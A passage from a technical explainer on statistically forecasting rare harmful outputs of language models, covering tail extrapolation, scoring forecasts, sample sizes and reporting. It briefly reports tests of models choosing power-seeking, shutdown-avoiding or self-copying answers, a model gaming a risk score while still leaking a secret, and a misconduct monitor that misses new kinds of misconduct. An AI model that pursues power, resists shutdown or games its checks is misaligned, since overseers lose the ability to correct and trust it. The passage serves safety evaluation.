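| Forecast for 100,000 prompts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 360 | −1.77 |
| Forecast for 10 million prompts | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 43 | −1.33 |
| Forecast for a billion prompts | 1 in a billion | 1 in 11 | −0.88 |

The fitted line has a = −10.32 and b = −29.82. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so

z = −(11.51 − 29.82) / (−10.32) = −1.77

which corresponds to a φ of about 0.3%. If the evaluator had taken one reply from each of the 999 prompts, the count would almost certainly have been zero.

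With only ten points, the highest one strongly affects the slope. If the most dangerous prompt had a φ of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 0.3% to about 7%.

### The worst prompt, the share above a threshold and the overall frequency

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, which can be very different for the same model. The worst-prompt forecast is the highest φ among n prompts, which is 0.9% for a million prompts in the invented example. This forecast matters most if users can find the worst prompt and send it repeatedly.

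The share of prompts above a threshold measures how many prompts produce the behaviour routinely. The forecaster finds the n at which the line reaches the threshold, and the forecast share is 1/n. In the example, about one prompt in 1.3 million has a φ above 1%. Wu and Hilton estimated a similar quantity, because only the prompts were random in their tests.

The overall frequency is closest to prevalence. Jones and colleagues express it as the chance of at least one harmful reply when n prompts get one reply each:

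1 − (1 − φ₁) × (1 − φ₂) × … × (1 − φₙ)

If the new prompts are independent, this chance depends only on the average φ, and when that average is small, the chance is about 1 − e^(−n × average φ). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also uses the average, but calculates it by fitting a beta distribution to the per-prompt probabilities. Jones and colleagues instead simulate the prompts, using the measured values for the common ones and the fitted line for those rarer than 1 in m.

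If all the prompts in the invented example follow the same line, the average φ is about 0.085 per 100,000. A million prompts would then have a 57% chance of producing at least one harmful reply, even though the worst prompt probably has a φ below 1%. About 40% of the average comes from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000, so the result depends heavily on the extrapolated part of the line.

The average applies only to the kind of prompt in the evaluation. If every prompt is an attempt to obtain dangerous instructions, the forecaster must multiply the average by the share of real traffic made up of such attempts. If one turn in 1,000 is such an attempt, 0.085 per 100,000 attempts becomes 0.085 per 100 million turns. The forecast also depends on what counts as a failure. When Broadwater converted failure rates into expected incidents, the ratios between models changed with the definition, for example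 when it included gibberish.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They fitted the line to evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and usually checked it against 10,000 to 90,000 others. For overall frequency, they simulated up to 500,000 prompts by drawing repeatedly from the same pool.

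They compared the line with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the evaluation prompts, not just the highest ten. They measured both methods' average errors in powers of ten, and the table shows these as factors.

| Quantity forecast | Average error with the straight line | Average error with the log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest φ | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
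| Share of prompts above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The log-normal method does badly because ordinary prompts determine its fit, while the forecast depends on extreme ones. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction to the theorem, uses human height to illustrate the problem. Heights follow a bell curve only within two or three standard deviations of the average, so the curve underestimates how tall the tallest people are. In the experiments, the log-normal method underestimated the highest φ 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

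The line's errors are still large. Its forecasts of the highest φ were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, highlights forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of which were within a factor of ten. Since the average error was a factor of 47, some of the misses must have been very large. However, many of the probabilities were too small to matter in practice, and at 1 in a trillion an error of a factor of 47 would rarely change a decision. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error from a factor of about 105 with 100 prompts to 22 with 1,000.

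In a separate experiment on misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up an assistant for a particular job. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

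When no prompt in the evaluation set had a probability above one half, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, and the line's advantage was much smaller. This case most resembles a forecast with no observed failures. The line's advantage remained very large for the share of prompts above one half, where its average error was a factor of 11, compared with about 12,600 for the other method.

In the most realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key word from the dangerous answer. Their forecasts of the highest φ were wrong by an average factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for forecasts that simply used the highest value in the evaluation set. But the fit needs ten prompts with positive estimates, so the researchers had already seen harmful replies. The test therefore supports the straight line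 for real replies, but not for forecasts made when no harmful replies have been observed.

The longest extrapolations covered nearly three orders of magnitude, from 100 prompts to 90,000. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion would cover six. Jones and colleagues consider this only slightly more extrapolation on their graph, but they did not test the line over that distance, and any bend in it could affect the forecast much more than over the shorter range.

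### Forecasts for new wordings

Angell and colleagues later used their importance-sampling estimates to forecast harm on prompts they had held back. They claim that the estimates can predict both average and worst-case harm on unseen prompts, but their published test covers only the worst case. They reused their 7,725 reworded requests, 25 versions of each original. They randomly assigned 30% to evaluation and 70% to a simulated deployment, then forecast the chance that at least one of n new prompts would have a φ above some threshold τ:

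P(highest φ > τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with φ at or below τ. The forecasts matched the results well at several thresholds.

The researchers present this as an application of extreme value theory, but they read F directly from the evaluation data without fitting a tail. F equals 1 above the highest measured φ, so the forecast chance of a higher φ is zero for any number of prompts. In the invented example, the method would rule out a φ above 1 in 10,000 even among a billion prompts.

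Another limitation is that nearly all the held-back prompts were rewordings of requests in the evaluation set, because a random split has only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of putting all 25 rewordings of a given request in the deployment set. The test therefore shows that evaluators can forecast the effect of new wordings of familiar requests. Holding back whole requests would better test how a model responds to new ones.

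Estimating average harm requires less theory, because the average φ of a random evaluation sample is an unbiased estimate of the average φ for new prompts from the same population. But if rare prompts account for most of the risk, a small sample will usually miss them, making the estimate too low.

### When the line gives the wrong answer

Schwarzer and Niekum separated the errors in these forecasts by cause. One cause is chance, which affects every forecast because the line depends on a few random prompts. When shares are assigned to the highest scores in the usual way, chance also tends to make the forecast too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated the highest φ more often than they underestimated it.

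The tail can also be curved, which makes the forecast too high if high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies and too low if they become rare more slowly. Extreme value theory gives only limited assurance that the tail is straight. For example, the maxima of a normal distribution approach the Gumbel family, but the normal distribution's tail still bends noticeably over several orders of magnitude.

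A separate cluster of dangerous prompts causes the most serious error. In the invented example, one prompt in 100,000 might use a trick that works half the time. An evaluation of 999 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case nobody could detect the trick from the ten highest scores. Yet it would add 0.5 per 100,000 to the average φ, about six times the forecast of 0.085.

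Forecasts from real users' prompts have been too low. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts with a toxicity label and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues generated their prompts by giving one model a single set of instructions, so those prompts were probably more alike than real users' prompts. Pernice and Aranguri similarly suggest that the straight line may reflect the mix of prompts in the data more than the model's behaviour.

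Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have extremely different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Attackers who learn from a model's refusals would make deployment prompts differ from evaluation prompts, even if the evaluator had sampled earlier traffic perfectly.

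A forecaster can partly check the line before relying on it. With 10,000 measured prompts, for example, they can fit the line to 1,000 and compare its forecast with the highest value among the other 9,000. A poor match would reveal curvature or a fairly common cluster, but this check can't detect clusters too rare to appear in any of the 10,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune the model so that the tail of its risk scores follows the line used for extrapolation, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tests. They caution that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking a secret later in its reply.

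### When every per-prompt estimate is zero

Outside evaluators usually lack the token probabilities needed for an exact calculation or for importance sampling. Even a developer can't calculate the probability of an answer in a single pass if the model reasons first, because that probability depends on the reasoning. In both cases the evaluator has to sample replies, and with 100 replies per prompt the smallest nonzero estimate is 1%.

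If none of the replies is harmful, every estimate of φ is zero, so no prompt has a score and a line can't be fitted. Smoothing the counts would make all the scores identical and leave the slope undefined, as in the extremism regression for GPT-5.4. Blending in a less safe model can produce positive estimates, but when fewer than two blends produce any harmful replies, Pernice and Aranguri set φ to one in a million by default. The result is then determined by that default.

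The upper bound may not improve much either, because replies to one prompt can be as closely related as turns from one user. Suppose 1,000 prompts get 100 replies each and none is harmful. If φ is tiny for every prompt, the 100,000 replies are almost independent samples, and the 95% bound on the average φ is 3 per 100,000. But if a few untested prompts always produce harm, the 99 extra replies to each tested prompt add no information, and the bound is 300 per 100,000, the same as with one reply per prompt. Without evidence about how the risk is spread among prompts, only the higher bound is safe.

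Rewording a request can also raise an estimate of zero. Angell and colleagues estimated φ at zero for one request to Qwen2.5-7B, but at 14% for a reworded version.

Exact token probabilities avoid estimates of zero, but only for answers that somebody has written down in advance. If one harmful sentence has a probability of 1 in a trillion, all the other harmful replies together could still have a probability of 1 in 1,000. Without any harmful replies to score or a reliable proxy for them, an evaluator has no tail to extrapolate, so the forecast again depends on the prior.

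## Scoring the forecast and stating what it supports

An evaluator can check a forecast after release, even one that rests mainly on a prior, by grading a sample of real traffic and comparing the count with the forecast. The choice of score matters a lot for rare categories because the two scores OpenAI's researchers use treat small counts very differently.

### Negative log-likelihood

For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood of each forecast. When rates are small, it is close to

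N × p − K × log p

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of graded turns and K is the number of cases among them. If the true rate is θ, K averages Nθ, and the average penalty is lowest when p equals θ. A forecaster therefore does best, on average, by stating an honest estimate. The table gives the penalty for four forecasts when the evaluator grades 700,000 turns.

| Forecast rate | Penalty if no case appears | Penalty if one case appears |
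|---|---|---|
| 0.25 per 100,000 | 1.75 | 14.7 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0007 | 20.7 |
| 1 in a trillion | almost 0 | 27.6 |
| Exactly zero | 0 | infinite |

Compared with the Jeffreys forecast of 0.25 per 100,000, a forecast of zero reduces the loss by at most 1.75 points and risks an unlimited loss if a case appears. But each tenfold cut in the forecast adds only 2.3 points of loss per observed case. A forecast of 1 in a trillion is therefore almost as overconfident as zero, yet its loss is only 13 points greater than the Jeffreys forecast's when one case appears.

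Thirteen points can easily disappear in an average over categories. If a forecast is too low by a factor of f, its penalty exceeds that of a perfect forecast by

K × (1/f − 1 + log f)

so the same relative error costs more in a category with more cases. GPT-5.4's sample contained about 2,260 cases of fabricated facts and 32 of extremism. A forecast of half the true rate would cost 436 extra points for fabricated facts and 6 for extremism. The actual extremism forecast, which was 3.5 times too low, cost about 18 points. A forecast for fabricated facts that was only 12% too low would have cost the same.

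When Williams and colleagues compared simulation with the previous model's rates, three common categories (fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking) accounted for 81% of the total difference in penalty, ignoring signs. The eleven categories of disallowed content together accounted for 7%, and extremism for 0.4%. Extremism accounted for a much larger share in the comparison with hard prompts, which left out the misconduct categories. A developer who cares about a rare category should publish its score separately, because the average would hardly change even if that forecast were badly wrong.

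### Multiplicative error

Most of the paper's descriptive results use multiplicative error instead, which is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. This gives every category equal weight, but it needs smoothing when a count is zero and is unstable when the count is small. Suppose a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000 is exactly right and the evaluator grades 700,000 turns. The expected count is 1.75, and the most likely results are these:

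| Cases observed | Chance of this count | Smoothed rate, per 100,000 | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.50 | 2.0 |

A perfect forecast has a 17% chance of appearing wrong by a factor of 3.5, about the same error as the extremism forecast. This happens when no cases are observed and the evaluator smooths the count by adding half a case. Adding a full case instead would reduce the factor to 1.75, so the smoothing constant largely determines the score.

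For counts this small, it is more useful to report the probability the forecast gave to a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This needs no smoothing, but the forecaster has to use the whole posterior, not just its mean. For example, the Jeffreys posterior from 200,000 clean turns gives a 12% chance of five or more cases, compared with 3% if the rate is fixed at the posterior mean of 0.25 per 100,000.

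### Results across all twenty categories

Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the simulated and observed rates across 60 combinations of category and model, from three releases. But a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which categories are common, because rates vary so widely between categories. GPT-5.4's ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 turns. For its twenty categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates unchanged.

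The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this unchanged-rate forecast. The data did not support it (p = 0.66), although simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories. The dominance of common categories does not explain this result, because the typical errors are still nearly equal when every category has equal weight on the logarithmic scale, at factors of 1.75 for simulation and 1.80 for the unchanged rates.

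Simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split favours simulation because it groups together the categories where a forecast of no change was wrong by at least that factor. The results for direction are more persuasive, since a forecast of no change cannot predict a direction. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes across all categories, including 12 of the 13 in disallowed content.

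The second registered hypothesis was that simulation would beat the regression on hard prompts. The table shows how the p-values for both hypotheses changed as the researchers revised the forecasts and corrected the data.

| Version of the analysis | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March 2026 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April 2026 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
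| Revised forecasts with corrected data | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers found two mistakes after they had seen the outcomes. One was an error in the code for the hard-prompt forecasts, and fixing it improved those forecasts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the previous rate look like a poor forecast, and this error alone accounts for the change from 0.20 to 0.66.

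Both corrections made simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect that the researchers chose them to improve the result. The p-value of 0.047 is still not confirmatory.

### Forecasts for later models

GPT-5.4 appears to be the only model for which OpenAI has published both a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome and the rates later observed. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and called the method experimental. In July, it said in the GPT-5.6 card that it had changed its simulation too much to fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates.

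The July card reports a median error of 1.2 for the new simulation, with larger errors in the rarer categories. OpenAI obtained that figure by having GPT-5.5 answer again in its own past conversations, so it measures how realistic the simulated product is rather than how accurate a forecast for a new model would be. The card also contains forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version. OpenAI released Astra in September, and the model-safety section of its card gave scores on hard prompts but no observed rates for Sol and no forecast of Astra's rates in chat.

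The harassment forecasts show why a forecast is hard to check after the method changes. The forecast was about 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the new method. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from changes in measurement or traffic. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and simulation until it has checked the old forecast, even if it uses new ones for the next model.

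### Planning the check

Before release, the evaluator should decide how many turns to grade and how many cases would lead them to reject the forecast. In 700,000 turns, the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 predicts about 9 cases, while the actual rate of 4.6 would produce about 32. If the evaluator had decided to reject the forecast at 18 or more cases, the chance of rejecting a correct forecast would have been 0.6%, and the chance of accepting the forecast of 1.3 when the true rate was 4.6 would have been about 0.3%. A sample of 300,000 turns, with a lower cutoff, would have kept both chances below 5%.

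The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the behaviour's rate. The table's last column extends a calculation by Kaur of how many prompts it takes to detect that a new model has half the failure rate of an old one. If the old model fails on 1% of prompts, a tester needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| True rate | Turns for a 95% chance of at least one case | Turns for about ten cases | Turns from each model to detect a halved rate |
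|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 per 100,000 | 65,000 | 220,000 | 810,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | 3.7 million |
| 1 per million | 3 million | 10 million | 37 million |
| 1 per 10 million | 30 million | 100 million | 370 million |

Ten cases are enough to estimate a rate to within roughly a factor of two. Detecting a halved rate takes more cases because both models' counts vary by chance. Even samples of 700,000 turns would be slightly too small for an 80% chance of showing that a successor had halved GPT-5.4's rate of extremism.

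For the rarest behaviours, an evaluator can oversample flagged traffic after release, just as they can before release. If a flag covers 1% of traffic and catches nearly all cases, 300,000 flagged turns contain about as many cases as 30 million turns sampled at random from all traffic.

### Testing the independence assumption

These sample sizes are valid only if turns are independent and the rate stays constant. The evaluator can test both assumptions by splitting the count by date. If the 32 extremism cases were independent and the two weeks of the sample had equal traffic, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about 5% of the time. A more uneven split would suggest that the rate had changed or that the cases came in clusters.

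Counting the users behind the cases would test for clusters more directly. OpenAI removed account identifiers before its researchers analysed the conversations, which protects users' privacy but prevents that count. An automated system could count the distinct users in each category before removing the identifiers, or the researchers could look for conversations with nearly identical wording.

The extremism forecast could be right only if a few users produced nearly all the cases, or if the simulated count was unusually low. If the cases came in groups of four, the forecast would predict about 2.3 groups, and the chance of seeing eight or more would be about 0.2%. If they came in groups of ten, it would predict 0.9 groups, and the chance of seeing three or more would be 6%.

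The comparison between methods also treats each category as a separate trial, although extremism, hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors have risen and fallen together. Reversing the signs of those four differences as a block raises the p-value for the comparison with hard prompts from 0.047 to 0.063, a small change that crosses the usual threshold of 0.05.

### What a clean result supports

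Kaur applies the exact upper bound to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model fails on none of them, its failure rate on such requests is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. That bound is 125 times GPT-5.4's rate of extremism in real use, and it applies only to requests like those in the test.

Kaur's likelihood ratio shows when a clean result is also good evidence of safety. Suppose the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable at the acceptable rate as at the unacceptable one, which is strong evidence of safety. With an unacceptable rate of 1 in 10,000, it is only 1.03 times as probable. For a clean result to be ten times as probable at the acceptable rate, the tester would need 458 prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, about 46,000 if it is 1 in 10,000 and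 about 460,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

These sample sizes depend on the gap between the two rates. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unacceptable rate instead of half, the last figure would fall from 460,000 to about 256,000. A developer could make a small test look adequate by choosing a very low acceptable rate after testing, so developers should state both rates beforehand.

By the same calculation, finding a single case can even be evidence for the lower of two rates. If graders find one case in 200,000 turns, that is 2.2 times as probable at a rate of 0.75 per 100,000 as at 1.5, because we would expect three cases at the higher rate. But when the rates being compared are 0.05 and 0.1 per 100,000, one case is 1.8 times as probable at the higher rate. A reader therefore needs to know which rates are being compared to tell whether one case is reassuring.

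### A reporting template

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact counts can be unclear if they use different units. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. The card gives the failure rate per prompt, but the rate per response, which matters more to users, is unknown.

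The next table is a template for one category, filled in with an invented example. In the example, graders have found no cases in 200,000 turns from the previous model in real use, and the developer wants to forecast the rate for its successor.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Number of cases, in the same unit as the sample | 0 turns |
| Sample size | Number and source of graded turns, with any clustering | 200,000 independent turns |
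| Grader sensitivity | Share of known cases caught, with a lower limit | 20 of 20, so at least 0.86 |
| Assumed change between models | Typical change and the allowance for a rise | Factor of 2.3, with an allowance of 4.0 |
| Point forecast | Mean rate and the prior behind it | 0.36 per 100,000, from the Jeffreys prior with drift |
| Upper bound | Rate and confidence level | 7.0 per 100,000, at 85% confidence or more |
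| Expected cases in use | Forecast and bound multiplied by the expected number of turns | 3,600 in a billion turns, or 70,000 at the bound |

The upper bound combines the limit from the sample, the allowance for change and the lower limit on sensitivity:

1.5 × 4.0 / 0.86 ≈ 7.0 per 100,000

Each of the three limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound guarantees only 85% confidence if the assumptions hold. A developer who wants 95% would have to set each limit at a higher confidence level, which would raise the combined bound.

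The entry for sensitivity should describe the known cases and give their number. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that its monitor for coding agents caught 97.6% of serious misconduct in 21 transcripts, each judged ten times, but only 69% in 63 borderline transcripts. Judging the same transcript repeatedly does not add new examples, so even a perfect score on 21 transcripts would establish a lower limit on sensitivity of only 87%.

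OpenAI also tested how the monitor might handle new types of misconduct by removing each category's description from its instructions. Fewer than half of the serious cases then reached the severity level that people mainly review. Sensitivity measured on familiar types of misconduct would therefore greatly overstate the monitor's sensitivity to a new type.

For attacks by skilled testers, the sample size should be the number of whole campaigns. Kaur points out that a tester who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run only one trial. To interpret a failed campaign, the developer needs to know how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and against an acceptable one. If both rates are 90%, the failure is equally probable for either model and provides no evidence about which kind the developer has.

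### Choosing between the point forecast and the bound

The point forecast and the upper bound can lead to different decisions. In the example, suppose a safeguard would cost $1 million and prevent every case in a billion turns. It is worth buying if the average harm per case exceeds about $280 at the point forecast of 3,600 cases, or about $14 at the bound of 70,000. A developer who values the harm at $5 or $5,000 per case would make the same decision with either number, but one who values it at $100 has to choose which number to use.

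Between $14 and $280, the point forecast is the better guide if the harms simply add up and the developer can introduce the safeguard later. Because the forecast is a mean, using it gives the lowest expected cost, provided that the prior is reasonable. If the forecast was much too low, the developer would soon learn this from early counts in real use.

The bound should determine the decision if the harm is irreversible or if many cases would overwhelm the people who have to respond. A regulator who rejects the developer's prior will also want to use the bound, but in this example would still have to accept the allowance for change between models.

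Severity also determines how much evidence a developer needs before release. In Kaur's rule, L is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and O is the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. The developer should release the model only if

P(clean result if unsafe) / P(clean result if safe) ≤ 1 / (L × O)

With L = 100 and even odds, the clean result must be at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. A sample of 200,000 clean turns from the new model meets that standard if the unsafe rate is 4.6 per 100,000 and the safe rate is half that. If the unsafe rate is 1 per 100,000 and the safe rate is again half that, the same sample is only 2.7 times as probable for a safe model, and the developer would need about 920,000 clean turns.

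If even one case of a harm would be intolerable, a sample of any practical size with no cases is too weak as evidence. After 200,000 turns with no cases, the Jeffreys prior gives a 98.6% chance of at least one case in the next billion, even if the model does not change. Graders would have to check about 60 billion turns and find no cases to bring the 95% bound on the expected number of cases in a billion turns down to 0.05. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms this rare. For example, a developer could show that the product has no access to the tool that the harmful action requires.
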